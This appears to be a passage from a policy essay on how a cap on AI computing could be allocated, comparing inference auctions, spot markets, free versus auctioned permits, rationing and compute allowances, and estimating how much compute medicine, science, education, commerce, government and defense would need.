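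A bid is the amount a user would gain by moving from last place to first, and a place halfway up is worth half as much. Suppose a bank and a student ask about the same report while a clinic asks about something else. The bank bids 8 cents, the student 2 and the clinic 6. The bank and the student are served together and their bids average 5 cents, so the clinic goes first, followed by the bank and then the student. The clinic gets its full 6 cents of value, the bank gets 4 and the student gets nothing, for a total of 10 cents. Serving the bank and the student first would yield 9 cents. Ordering purely by bid would yield 11, but it would put the clinic between the bank and the student.

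Each user pays the value that the others lose because of its bid. To calculate that loss, the system sets the user's bid to zero, works out the best order again, and measures how much more value the others would get.

| User | Order if its bid were zero | Others' value in that order | Others' value now | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Bank, student, clinic | 8 + 1 = 9 cents | 4 + 0 = 4 cents | 5 cents |
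| Bank | Clinic, student, bank | 6 + 1 = 7 cents | 6 + 0 = 6 cents | 1 cent |
| Student | Clinic, bank, student | 6 + 4 = 10 cents | 6 + 4 = 10 cents | Nothing |

Under this rule, users do best by bidding what faster service is worth to them. The clinic pays 5 cents whether it bids 6 or 60. If it bid 4, it would pay nothing but go last, and lose a place worth 6 cents to it.

Harris and colleagues tested the auction on one H100 chip with a queue of 1,024 requests and invented bids. Compared with a system that grouped requests in the same way but ignored bids, the auction raised welfare, the total value to users, by 12–18.6% when request values were independent of each other and by up to 100% when they were related. It achieved about 80% of the welfare of ordering purely by bid, but ordering purely by bid made the average wait for a response to begin up to 12 times longer.

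The benefit depends on a long queue. With batches of only 32 requests, welfare rose by 1%. Welfare fell by about 10% when software placed the bids and had to keep each user within a budget. The design doesn't yet prevent users from colluding, and it assumes the system will eventually serve every request. That is realistic for a busy hour, but under a tight cap, demand could exceed capacity all day, so the system would also need a rule for refusing requests.

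### A spot price for work that can wait

Another design from November 2026 would change the price as capacity becomes scarce. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (Zhu, 2026) describes a provider that sells two services. Interactive service has a fixed price and a guaranteed speed. Spot service has a price that can change every 15 minutes, and the provider may interrupt the work but must finish it by a deadline.

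Chips can process more requests together when users don't need fast answers. For the three models in Zhu's simulation, each interactive token takes up capacity that could have produced 1.24 to 1.51 spot tokens. A cap in GPU-hours would therefore yield more tokens if more users were willing to wait.

The most profitable spot price is halfway between the interactive price and the provider's cost of serving spot work, including the value of other work it displaces. If the interactive price is $3 per million tokens and spot work costs the provider only 20 cents because chips are spare, the spot price is $1.60, close to the half-price discount that providers commonly offer. If chips become scarce and the cost rises to $1.60, the spot price rises to $2.30.

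Zhu simulated a week on 512 chips, with a sudden rush for a new model and an order from the grid operator to cut power. The provider made 7.4% more profit than it would have by always charging half price for spot work. Spot buyers' surplus, the value of the service to them minus what they paid, rose by 6.5% because the provider completed more of their work, although their average wait rose from 11 to 15 minutes. On days without a rush or a power cut, profit rose by only 2.5%. Zhu's fleet and prices are illustrative, so these percentages give only a rough idea of what a real provider could expect.

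A binding cap might also leave less spare capacity than in the simulation, where interactive work used only 49% of the chips on average. Zhu treats the provider as a monopolist over its spare capacity. In a competitive market, the spot price in the second example would be $1.60 instead of $2.30. If a cap made it hard for new providers to enter, prices would probably stay closer to the monopoly level.

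The auction and the spot market both allocate compute by willingness to pay, which may not match need. Harris and colleagues maximize the total monetary value that users place on earlier service, and Zhu maximizes the provider's profit. In *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026) calculate that offering two speeds at different prices would earn a seller 26–66% more profit than the best single service.

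### What happened to free carbon permits

The European Union began capping carbon emissions from power stations and factories in 2005. At first it gave away nearly all the permits, partly to win the support of large emitters. Electricity prices rose anyway, because a power company that used a free permit gave up the chance to sell it. A typical coal station emits about 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, so a permit price of €20 a tonne added €17 to the cost of each MWh.

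*CO2 Cost Pass Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated that German and Dutch power companies passed on 60–100% of this cost. Customers paid much as if the companies had bought their permits, and the companies kept the money. In a model of four countries' power markets, free permits were worth €5.3–7.7 billion to the companies at that permit price. Rising gas prices make the pass-through estimates less certain, but the reason for the higher power prices is clear.

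Regulators later made power companies buy their permits at auction. According to CE Delft (2021), a Dutch consultancy, the European Commission was convinced that the companies were making windfall profits. Heavy industry kept its free permits. *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS 2008-2019* (De Bruyn, Juijn and Schep, 2021) estimates that 15 industries made €30–50 billion in extra profit over those years, mostly by charging customers for permits they had received free. Airlines had to buy some of their permits and lost about €150 million. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch commissioned the study, and it is hard to measure how much of the permit cost companies passed on, but the estimate does account for sales lost to higher prices.

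AI companies would probably do the same with free permits. In the earlier example, a GPU-hour cost $3 before the cap and $5 after it. A provider with a free permit would still charge $5, because using the permit means giving up the $2 it could get by selling it.

Companies may pass on less of the cost if producing more now earns them more free permits later, as it would under Bornstein and Bedi's formula. But de Bruyn and colleagues warn that tying permits to current output encourages overproduction. Under a fixed AI cap, companies could not all produce more, so they would bid up permit prices instead.

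Free permits are also hard to take back. About 43% of EU permits were still free in July 2026, according to RMF24's *KE szykuje trzęsienie ziemi w systemie ETS. Chodzi o gigantyczne pieniądze*. That month the European Commission proposed letting industries such as steel and cement keep some free permits until 2038 instead of 2034. Companies would get 80% of their free permits once they had plans to invest in cutting emissions and the rest after investing, according to Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026).

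Even these conditions met resistance, and diplomats described them as the main point of friction among governments, according to Makuch's *EU countries clash over free carbon permits in ETS overhaul* (2026). Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported that by November a leaked compromise included concessions on free permits. A government that gave AI companies free permits to ease them into a cap could expect similar resistance when it tried to end the free permits.

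### New entrants and hoarding

Companies that start after a government has handed out free permits need another way to get them. South Korea's carbon market keeps a reserve for these newcomers. Its cap for 2026 to 2030 is 2.5 billion tonnes, according to *Compare ETS* by ICAP, a partnership of governments that run or plan carbon markets. ICAP reports that about 2.1 billion permits will be free, 260 million will be auctioned and 89 million will be for new entrants.

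The reserve for newcomers is about 3.5% of the total. Under an AI cap of 100 million GPU-hours a month, the same share would give all new companies together 3.5 million GPU-hours, which they could use up quickly. An auction needs no reserve because newcomers can bid like everyone else, but they need enough cash to win.

Companies may also hold on to permits they don't need, either as a precaution or to keep them from competitors. The evidence from carbon markets is only suggestive. South Korea's carbon market traded 5.66 million tonnes in 2015, its first year, and 54.72 million in 2021, according to Argus Media. The 2015 figure is about 1% of the current yearly cap. Companies may have traded so little at first because they were hoarding permits or because they were new to trading.

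AI permits could expire each month so that companies could not stockpile them. A rich company could still buy permits and leave them unused to hold back a rival. A government could limit how many permits one company may hold, or take back unused hours, as supercomputer managers do.

Issuing too many permits lowers their price. De Bruyn and colleagues report that EU carbon permits cost well under €10 a tonne from 2012 until early 2018, after years of overgenerous allocation. If a government handed out AI permits for more compute than users wanted, the permits would be almost worthless and the cap would not limit use.

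### Who would collect the scarcity rent

Auctions let the public collect money that companies would keep if permits were free. The EU's carbon market has raised €260 billion since 2013, according to Reuters, and some governments use their share to cover budget shortfalls. RMF24 reports that only 5% of the revenue goes into cutting emissions. The European Commission now wants governments to spend at least half of the revenue on that. Christoph would use revenue from AI permits to pay for auditors and for public AI infrastructure in countries that lack it. A government could also buy computing time for hospitals and schools, or pay everyone an equal dividend.

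In the earlier example of 100 million GPU-hours a month, the scarcity rent comes to $200 million. Who gets it depends on the rule.

| How the government divides the hours | Cost of an extra hour to a user | Who gets the rent |
|---|---|---|
| Gives providers free permits | $5 | Providers |
| Auctions permits to providers | $5 | The government |
| Gives users permits they may sell | $3 plus a permit worth $2 | Users who receive permits |
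| Gives users quotas at $3 an hour that they may not sell | Not legally available | Quota holders, as cheap service |
| Holds the price at $3 and follows a priority list | $3, if the user ranks high enough | Users near the top, as cheap service |

AI use would be priced the same whether the government gave permits away or auctioned them, so an auction would not make AI cheaper for a clinic unless the government spent some of the proceeds on subsidizing the clinic's use. A provider that ran its own inference auction or spot market would keep the proceeds. If it also had to buy permits from the government, competition for those permits would pass much of that money on to the public.

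The rent could be much larger than $200 million if the cap left existing chips idle. Their owners would compete for customers who held permits and might rent out a chip for little more than the cost of running it. If they charged $1 an hour and users still paid $5 in total, a permit would be worth $4. The permit holders would gain $400 million a month, half of it at the expense of the chip owners.

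## Whether a cap favors the wealthiest users

Unless the government holds the price down, a cap makes AI service more expensive, and rich people can afford that more easily. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) describes running out of tokens on ChatGPT's $20-a-month plan and hesitating over the $100 plan, which offers five times as much. O'Malley treats this as a minor annoyance for a middle-class writer, but people who can't afford enough compute could fall behind in everyday life if AI agents come to manage money and argue with the government over benefits.

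### Who pays for AI now

Richer Americans already use most AI services more than poorer Americans do. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed about 5,000 American adults in March and April 2026 and compared the household incomes of each service's weekly users.

| | Income below $50,000 | Income of $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 24% | 50% |
| Claude users | 6% | 80% |
| Microsoft Copilot users | 15% | 64% |
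| ChatGPT users | 17% | 60% |
| Google Gemini users | 20% | 56% |
| Meta AI users | 32% | 37% |

Only 201 respondents used Claude, so its figures are the least certain. Meta AI's users are poorer than the population as a whole, so low-income Americans do use AI when a free service is easy to reach.

Few households of any income pay for AI. According to Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026), about 3% of the bank's households did so in early 2026, and they spent a median of $20 a month. Only 7% of those who paid spent more than $100. Households with incomes above $125,000 were the most likely to pay, but median spending grew fastest among those with incomes of $75,000 to $125,000.

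Consumer Edge, a firm that analyzes card payments, found that about 5% of cardholders with incomes of at least $150,000 paid for AI in early 2026, compared with about 2.4% in the lowest income group. Both shares had roughly doubled in a year, so the gap widened from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points, but the richest were still a little over twice as likely to pay as the poorest.

Household spending doesn't include the heaviest use, which employers pay for. Ipsos found that a third of people who use AI for work have a service from their employer, while half rely only on free access or their own subscriptions. Some of Apple's software engineers can reportedly use $300 of tokens a day, according to Epoch AI. Over 20 working days that comes to $6,000, or 300 times what the median paying household spends in a month.

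Small firms can rarely match such budgets. In Asia Times, the investor Nilesh Jasani puts the cost of serious work with coding agents at $4,000 per developer per month, an expense that might bankrupt a start-up but would barely affect a large company. Jasani gives no source for most of the figures, so the evidence on firms is weaker than the evidence on households. Still, CoreWeave began asking smaller customers for three-year contracts, which also suggests that small firms are at a disadvantage.

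The differences between countries are much larger. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, and Nigeria only 0.2 times as much, a 23-fold gap. Anthropic also found that, across countries, 1% higher income per person went with 0.7% more use. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person (10^0.7 = 5.0). *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) uses the same data to argue that income does not explain the differences among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Internet access and the kinds of jobs people do also matter. Within the United States, use was evening out, and Anthropic estimated in January 2026 that the states could reach equal use per person in two to five years if the trend continued.

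### Could cheaper models keep basic use affordable?

Epoch AI expects a shortage to move everyday users to smaller models, but it doesn't expect the change to hurt them much. Small models are improving so fast that they should soon match today's best models. Prices have also fallen as models improved. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost half as much as the older Claude 2, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o at between a quarter and a sixth of GPT-4's price.

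A task costs the price of a GPU-hour multiplied by the chip time it uses. In the earlier example, the cap raised the price of a GPU-hour from $3 to $5. A household would pay no more than before if its model used 40% less chip time per answer, and switching to a model a tenth of the size would cut chip time by far more than that.

Under a cap, more efficient software might not lower what a household pays for AI. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $5 and new software lets every chip do twice as much work. The household needs half as much chip time, but a bank that would have paid $5 for an hour might now pay $10, because it can get twice as much done. If enough businesses have profitable work waiting, the price doubles and the household pays what it paid before. Without a cap, companies would respond to the higher price by adding chips.

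The price cuts of 2026 only partly support Epoch AI's view. Token prices fell that year even though chip rents rose, but the supply of chips was growing quickly. Subscribers also kept paying about $20 a month while companies repeatedly reduced what they got for it.

The reply works best for tasks that don't get harder when other people have better models. Someone who wants help with a letter to a landlord needs a model that writes good letters, and a cheap one will probably do. The reply is much less convincing if the landlord has an agent that can spend all day looking for weaknesses in the tenant's case. The outcome of a dispute depends on how the tenant's model compares with the landlord's, and a price increase widens the gap between them even if both models get better.

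### Four users under one cap

A small example shows how a cap can favor wealthy users, and when an equal ration would do better. Suppose four users share an AI service, and each buys *n* − *p*/*w* units at price *p*, where *n* is the user's need and *w* is the user's wealth. Two users need 10 units and two need 6. In each pair, one user is wealthy (*w* = 2) and the other is poor (*w* = ½). When the price rises by 1, a wealthy user buys half a unit less and a poor user buys two units less.

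In an example with two wealthy and two poor users, total demand is 32 − 5*p* units, where *p* is the price. At a price of 1, they buy 27 units. If the government caps the total at 20, the price has to rise to 2.4. Each wealthy user then cuts back by 0.7 units and each poor user by 2.8, so the poor users bear 80% of the cut.

The alternatives are to give everyone 5 units, or to have officials set amounts according to need. The table also includes a more unequal case, with *w* = 4 for the wealthy users and *w* = ¼ for the poor ones. The last row is the sum of the squares of the users' shortfalls, meaning how much less they get than they need. A lower score is better, and squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones with the same total.

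| User | Price | Price, greater inequality | Equal ration | List based on true need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs 10, wealthy | 8.8 | 9.65 | 5 | 7 |
| Needs 10, poor | 5.2 | 4.35 | 5 | 7 |
| Needs 6, wealthy | 4.8 | 5.65 | 5 | 3 |
| Needs 6, poor | 1.2 | 0.35 | 5 | 3 |
| Squared shortfalls | 48.96 | 64.03 | 52 | 36 |

In the first case, price does slightly better than the ration because it gives more to users with greater needs. In the second case, price does much worse, and a wealthy user who needs 6 units gets more than a poor user who needs 10. A tighter cap also helps the ration. With the original wealth and a cap of 18, price scores 66.64 and an equal ration of 4.5 units scores 65.

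The list based on need does best by far, but only if officials know what people need. Suppose one low-need user claims to need 10. The officials then give 6 units to each of the three who claim high need and 2 to the honest low-need user, and the score worsens from 36 to 48. The false claim doubles that user's share from 3 to 6, so the other low-need user has a strong incentive to do the same. Once everyone claims to need 10, everyone gets 5, and the list scores 52, the same as the ration.

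The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the general rule. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity…*, considered goods such as medical care and legal aid, which society may want to reach the neediest people whatever their income. Weitzman defined the ideal share as what each person would buy if everyone had the same income. In the notation of the example, the average advantage of price over an equal ration is:

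advantage per user = variance of *n* − variance of *p*/*w*

The first term measures how much needs differ, which an equal ration ignores. The second measures how much differences in wealth distort what people buy. In the first case, the advantage of price over an equal ration is 4 − 3.24 = 0.76 per user, or 52 − 48.96 = 3.04 for all four. In the more unequal case, it is 4 − 7.01 = −3.01 per user. Price therefore works better than rationing when needs vary widely, but worse when incomes do.

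Officials can't observe need directly, but Weitzman also gave a version of the test that they could apply to sales records. Pricing does better than rationing if more than half of the variation in what people buy is between people with the same income. In the example, that share is 55% in the first case and 36% in the second.

Most of the variation in who pays for AI subscriptions in the United States is probably between people with similar incomes, since about 95% of the richest cardholders in Consumer Edge's data don't pay for one. That favors allocating by price, at least for service beyond the basics. A worldwide cap would cover much greater differences in income, which would strengthen the case for an equal ration. Settling the question would require figures for tokens used at each income level, but the surveys count users and subscribers instead. Weitzman's formula also assumes that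 need is unrelated to income, whereas the two are probably linked for AI because well-paid office jobs involve more work that a model can help with.

### Is AI an essential?

Weitzman's measure only makes sense if society cares who gets this particular service, and not just how well off people are overall. The economist James Tobin argued in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (1970) that some goods deserve that treatment. According to Dimand (2003), Tobin wanted cash payments to reduce poverty in general, and equal shares outside the market for goods "essential to life and citizenship". Weitzman notes that Tobin also stressed that the choice between price and quota depends on whether supply can respond. If people want more bread, a higher price gets bakers to bake more, while a ration at a low price may discourage them. A serving cap fixes the supply by law, so that objection to rationing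 is much weaker.

AI isn't clearly essential yet. Epoch AI found in 2026 that half of American adults had used it in the previous week. But in a poll that Bank of America Institute cites, 37% of respondents said that none of the listed uses, such as translation and search summaries, was practical or helpful to them. AI could quickly become essential if banks or benefit offices start to assume that everyone has an AI assistant, much as many now assume that everyone has a smartphone.

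### When rationing helps the poor

The case for rationing is weaker if the aim is to make poor people better off and AI is just one of the things they might want. In the earlier example, customers value a GPU-hour at anywhere from $0 to $10. Here we assume there is enough for half of them, and we ignore the cost of running the chips to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Rule | Average gain per customer |
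|---|---|
| Sell at $5, and sellers keep the money | $1.25 |
| Hand out hours free by lottery | $2.50 |
| Sell at $5, and share the money equally | $3.75 |

A lottery is better for customers than a price whose proceeds go to someone else. Selling the hours and sharing the proceeds among customers is better still, and no customer does worse under it than in the lottery. Someone who values an hour at $2 gets a dividend of $2.50, whereas the lottery gives them a half chance of an hour worth $2 to them. It therefore matters a great deal who collects the scarcity rent, and Weitzman warned that the use of the money might be "the most relevant consideration of all".

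Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution Through Markets*, studied how a government should regulate a market when it wants to help the poor but can't identify them. If buyers are poorer than sellers, or the reverse, the government should tax the trade and pay the proceeds to the poorer side. Under a serving cap, users are probably poorer on average than the owners of the chips, so the result supports auctioning permits and paying users a dividend. If inequality is large within one side of the market, and people's choices reveal who is poor, it may be better to control the price and ration.

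That second result applies more readily to sellers than to buyers, because someone who accepts a very low price for their labor is probably poor, but someone who buys an expensive AI service probably isn't. In a draft of the paper, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018) concluded that, under certain conditions, the government should never ration buyers if it can pay everyone a lump sum. The poorest people buy nothing, so they benefit from a payment but not from a lower price. If lump-sum payments are impossible, rationing buyers can be the best option.

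Dworczak (2024), in *Inequality and Market Design*, gives a rough threshold for when a single price is best. Suppose a government values an extra dollar more for some people than for others, and the average value is 1. If customers' willingness to pay is spread evenly, as in the example, and the government shares out the revenue, a single price is best as long as the average value of a dollar is no more than 2 in every group with the same willingness to pay. If the average is above 2 in some group, adding a cheaper option that customers get only some of the time may help. Rich customers pay the full price to be certain of service, which lets the government charge less for the uncertain option.

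AI companies already do something similar for profit. They sell a cheap plan that stops when the allowance runs out and an expensive one that rarely stops. Whether a government should do the same depends on why some people will pay more than others. If the reason is mostly their work or interests, a cheap rationed plan would go largely to people who don't care much about AI.

### Equal dividends or equal rations that people can sell

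A government that wants to treat everyone equally could auction the capped supply and pay everyone an equal dividend, or give everyone an equal ration and let them trade. For the four users in the first case, both methods give each user the same value. An auction raises 20 × 2.4 = 48, so each user gets a dividend of 12. A ration of 5 units is also worth 5 × 2.4 = 12.

| User | Units used | Auction payment, less dividend | Trade from a ration of 5 |
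|---|---|---|---|
| Needs 10, wealthy | 8.8 | 21.12 − 12 = 9.12 | Buys 3.8 for 9.12 |
| Needs 10, poor | 5.2 | 12.48 − 12 = 0.48 | Buys 0.2 for 0.48 |
| Needs 6, wealthy | 4.8 | 11.52 − 12 = −0.48 | Sells 0.2 for 0.48 |
| Needs 6, poor | 1.2 | 2.88 − 12 = −9.12 | Sells 3.8 for 9.12 |

Each user ends up with the same service and the same money either way. The poor user with low needs sells 3.8 units that were worth 5.51 to them and ends up 3.61 better off than under a ban on sales. But resale distributes the service exactly as the price would have, and in the more unequal case it raises the squared shortfalls from 52 to 64.03. Weitzman made this point about legal markets in ration coupons, which make both buyer and seller better off but don't necessarily get more of the good to the people who need it most.

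The example assumes that the extra money doesn't change how much people buy. A poor user would probably spend some of it on AI, but this would happen under both schemes because the ration and the dividend are worth the same. The schemes differ more in practice. A ration covers the same amount of AI use when the price jumps, while a dividend based on last month's auction might cover less. A dividend is simpler to run, since nobody has to find a buyer for a few spare units, but a later government could more easily divert the money.

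### A universal compute allowance

In a May 2024 podcast interview, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman suggested that "universal basic compute" might suit the future better than a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. Because people could sell it, the share would be much the same as an equal dividend, and poor people with modest needs would probably sell most of theirs.

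Another option is an allowance that people can't sell. Suppose the government gives each of the four users 4 units that they must use or lose, and auctions the remaining 4. The wealthy high-need user buys all of those, leaving the users with 8, 4, 4 and 4 units. The squared shortfalls total 48, which is lower than under either price alone or the equal ration. The total is also 48 in the more unequal case, where it was 64.03 under price alone. But the poor user who needs 10 units does worse, getting 4 instead of the 5.2 that price alone would have provided in the first case. Guaranteeing a minimum also leaves less for sale, and the price of extra units rises from 2.4 to 4. Poor people with unusually high needs, such as a disabled person who relies on an AI reader, would need a supplement.

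Letting people buy extra service on top of a free or subsidized allowance also makes it harder to direct help to the poor. If light users tend to be poor, a government might subsidize a small package meant for them, but when people may top up, heavy users take that package too and buy the rest privately (Kang and Watt, 2026, *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution*).

Suppose there are equal numbers of light, medium and heavy users, and the government values a dollar given to them at $1.60, $0.90 and $0.50, respectively. Spent elsewhere, the same dollar would be worth $1.10. A subsidy that reached only light users would be worthwhile, but if everyone takes it, the average value is $1.00 and the money is better spent elsewhere. Where the neediest people are also the heaviest users, as with disability care, Kang and Watt find that topping up does no harm.

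A ban on topping up would make people choose between the public service and a private subscription, as they generally have to choose between public and private housing. The ban would be hard to enforce for AI, since many people already use more than one service. Consumer Edge found that between 31% and 48% of other AI brands' customers also use OpenAI. Kang and Watt also assume the private market can always supply more at the same cost. Under a cap it can't, which is why the allowance in the four-user example made extra units so much more expensive.

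A universal allowance could guarantee everyone a good chatbot, but it would do little to close the gap between people with agents and people without them. Epoch AI calculates that the world's Blackwell chips could generate about 7 million tokens a month for every person on earth if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 150,000 if each had 128,000. If a government reserved a tenth of that capacity for equal allowances and each answer took 1,000 tokens, a person could make about 700 of the shorter requests a month, or 23 a day, which is plenty for ordinary questions. The allowance would cover only 15 of the longer requests, and an agent could easily make that many in one task.

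Equal token allowances also wouldn't give users equal service. Models split text in non-Latin scripts into two to six times as many tokens as text in Latin scripts, according to Jasani in Asia Times. If that is right, an Arabic speaker would get a sixth to a half as many answers as an English speaker from the same allowance.

The size of each person's dividend would depend mostly on how many people shared it. Epoch AI counts 3.4 million Blackwell chips at the end of 2025, enough for about 2.5 billion GPU-hours a month. If a cap added $2 of scarcity rent to each hour, as in the earlier example, the rent would total about $5 billion a month. That would be about 60 cents each if everyone in the world shared it, or about $15 each if only the 340 million people in the United States did, which would cover most of an ordinary subscription. A national dividend could make basic AI affordable for poor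 Americans, but if the chips' owners and the governments that tax them are in rich countries, it would do nothing for people in Nigeria, who already use AI least.

If people couldn't sell their allowance, many would leave it unused, at least at first, so providers would need permission to sell any capacity still unclaimed when it became available. Officials could also promise more total hours than they had reserved, as they could with wartime gasoline coupons, but they would have to cut the allowance or enlarge the reserve as more people began to use AI.

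## Medicine, science, education, commerce, government and defense compared

Even if every individual got an equal allowance, a government would still have to decide how much AI service hospitals, laboratories, schools, companies, public offices and armed forces should get. Work has the strongest claim to protected capacity when it can't wait, has no good substitute, benefits people who don't pay for it, and is done by organizations that can't afford the market price. Each of the six sectors includes some work that fits this description and a lot that doesn't. The amount of compute each sector needs is also uncertain, because AI companies publish total tokens but rarely break them down by sector.

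### How much AI would medicine need?

Americans made about 1.0 billion visits to doctors' offices in 2019, or 3.2 per person, according to Ashman, Santo and Okeyode, in *Characteristics of Office-based Physician Visits by Age, 2019*. Suppose AI uses 50,000 tokens on each visit. That is generous for today's tasks. Four kinds of hospital billing work described in *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle* needed about 2,200 to 3,400 tokens of input each. Litowitz and colleagues put a differential diagnosis, which lists the illnesses that could explain a patient's symptoms, at 2,000 to 5,000. The yearly total would be:

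1 billion visits × 50,000 tokens = 5 × 10^13, or 50 trillion tokens

Google processed 980 trillion tokens in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total*. That rate comes to 11.8 quadrillion a year, of which a year of American doctor visits would have taken about 0.4%. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that its volume had passed 3.2 quadrillion a month by May 2026, which lowers the share to 0.13%. AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter* reported that in October Google's APIs alone were handling 32 billion tokens a minute. At that rate, they would process a year of doctor visits in 26 hours.

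The answer is very different if agents do the work. An agent that takes 40 steps and rereads a 125,000-token patient record at each step uses 5 million tokens. The last column below uses the estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for all providers together.

| Tokens per visit | Kind of use | Tokens a year | Share of Google's volume, May 2026 | Share of all providers' volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
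| 50,000 | Notes, billing and a few questions | 50 trillion | 0.13% | 0.03% |
| 250,000 | The same work, run five times as a check | 250 trillion | 0.65% | 0.16% |
| 5 million | One agent working through the record | 5 quadrillion | 13% | 3% |
| 25 million | The agent, run five times | 25 quadrillion | 65% | 16% |

If everyone in the world saw a doctor as often as Americans do, using one agent per visit would take about 80% as many tokens as providers now process in total. A provider that kept the record in memory between steps would need much less chip time than these token shares suggest. Token totals mostly reflect computing effort rather than practical value, according to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, so medicine's small share doesn't show how important it is.

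Running an AI agent several times on the same case makes diagnosis safer, but with diminishing returns. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, had an agent question simulated patients, order tests and make a diagnosis in 551 cases based on real hospital records. They accepted a diagnosis only when repeated runs largely agreed, and left the other cases to doctors. With three runs per case, the agent settled 52% of cases and got seven wrong. With five runs it settled 49% and got three wrong, and with ten it settled 46% and got one wrong. Going from five runs to ten doubled token use, avoided two errors and gave doctors about 17 more cases to review.

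Hospitals also have a fairly good substitute for the leading commercial models. In the same tests, the best open model, which a hospital can run on its own machines, got 90.0% of diagnoses right, against 90.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The tests used only text and covered seven conditions. On a harder set of published cases, the open model scored 72%. Running a model locally is also expensive. Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for clinical AI*, cite one health system whose GPU servers cost more than $200,000, and expect such costs to rule out many smaller hospitals. Combining requests is a cheaper way to save. In one study they cite, putting 50 questions about patient records into a single prompt cut the cost by a factor of up to 17.

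Medical work varies widely in urgency. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a month-long pilot at a Brussels hospital in which 28 doctors had 482 conversations with an AI assistant, mostly to summarize records, look things up and draft notes. A hospital could prepare many of those summaries the night before an appointment, but the scan of someone who has just had a stroke has to be analyzed immediately.

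Medical providers in rich countries can probably afford the market price of AI for ordinary use. *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle* quotes prices of $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. At those prices, AI for a visit that used 45,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens would cost 13 cents. If a cap raised prices by two-thirds, as in the earlier example, it would cost 22 cents, which is very little for a clinic that charges $100 for the visit. With the same mix of tokens, an agent would cost $13 per visit, and five runs would cost $65.

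Much smaller costs would matter to poorer clinics. *Computational paradigms for antimicrobial resistance prediction* reports that in poorly resourced settings, cost and infrastructure often determine whether a hospital can keep using language models against drug-resistant infections. Because those infections spread, when a hospital can't afford the models, people who never visit it would also miss the benefit.

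### The same arithmetic for the other uses

Except in the last row, the amounts per person in the next table are assumptions chosen to show the scale of each use in the United States. The last row applies the average rate of Meta's employees to two million software developers.

| Use | Assumption | Tokens a year | Share of all providers' volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1 billion visits at 50,000 tokens | 50 trillion | 0.03% |
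| Schools | 50 million pupils at 20,000 tokens a day for 180 days | 180 trillion | 0.1% |
| Science | 1 million researchers at 5 million tokens a day for 250 days | 1.25 quadrillion | 0.8% |
| Federal civilian offices | 2 million staff at 50,000 tokens a day for 250 days | 25 trillion | 0.02% |
| Defense | 3 million staff at 50,000 tokens a day for 250 days | 37.5 trillion | 0.02% |
| Commerce | 2 million developers at about 700 million tokens a month | 17 quadrillion | 11% |

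On these assumptions, commercial software development alone uses eleven times as much compute as the other five uses together. It uses so much because agents do the developers' work, and any of the other uses could grow in the same way. A government could protect those five today while taking very little compute from companies, but it would have to take much more if doctors and civil servants started using agents as programmers do.

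### Would a market underserve science and education?

Litowitz and colleagues argue that a market would give too little compute to basic science, public health and education. In their example, a question about how antibiotic resistance works could help millions of people but earns nothing for the person who asks it, while a question about getting more clicks on an advertisement pays at once. They also cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's paradox that buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to buy it. Buyers will therefore prefer routine jobs with a known payoff to research that might produce nothing useful.

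The argument is right about the direction of the bias, but Litowitz and colleagues don't measure its size. Governments already fund research because markets pay too little for it, and a scientist with a large enough grant can bid for GPU-hours like anyone else. A laboratory whose grant is too small will also be short of microscopes and technicians, so more money would help it more than free computing. Arrow's paradox is also weaker for regular users, since a laboratory can learn from experience what a hundred questions usually yield, even if it can't value the next one.

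A cap strengthens the case for reserving hours. Grants are usually fixed a year or more ahead, so a jump in the price of compute could stop a project halfway. Larger grants would not solve this, because under a cap some of the extra money would only raise the price, as any subsidy would.

Scientific work can often wait, even when it needs a lot of compute. In 2025 Google gave its "AI co-scientist", a group of cooperating agents, a question that José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years on, about how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. After two days, its top-ranked answer matched the team's unpublished finding, though the team's earlier papers had contained strong hints. A provider could have run the job at night or in the gaps between urgent requests. A smaller model is a poor substitute for this kind of work, but it may be good enough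 for sorting papers or cleaning data.

Education needs much less compute, and timing matters more. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified about 10% of messages as requests for tutoring or teaching. A pupil stuck during a lesson needs an answer within seconds, while a teacher can wait until evening for a worksheet.

How a school uses the model may matter more than the model's quality. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students received different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm to exam scores. Both versions used GPT-4,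 so the difference came from the instructions and the teachers' hints, which take very little compute.

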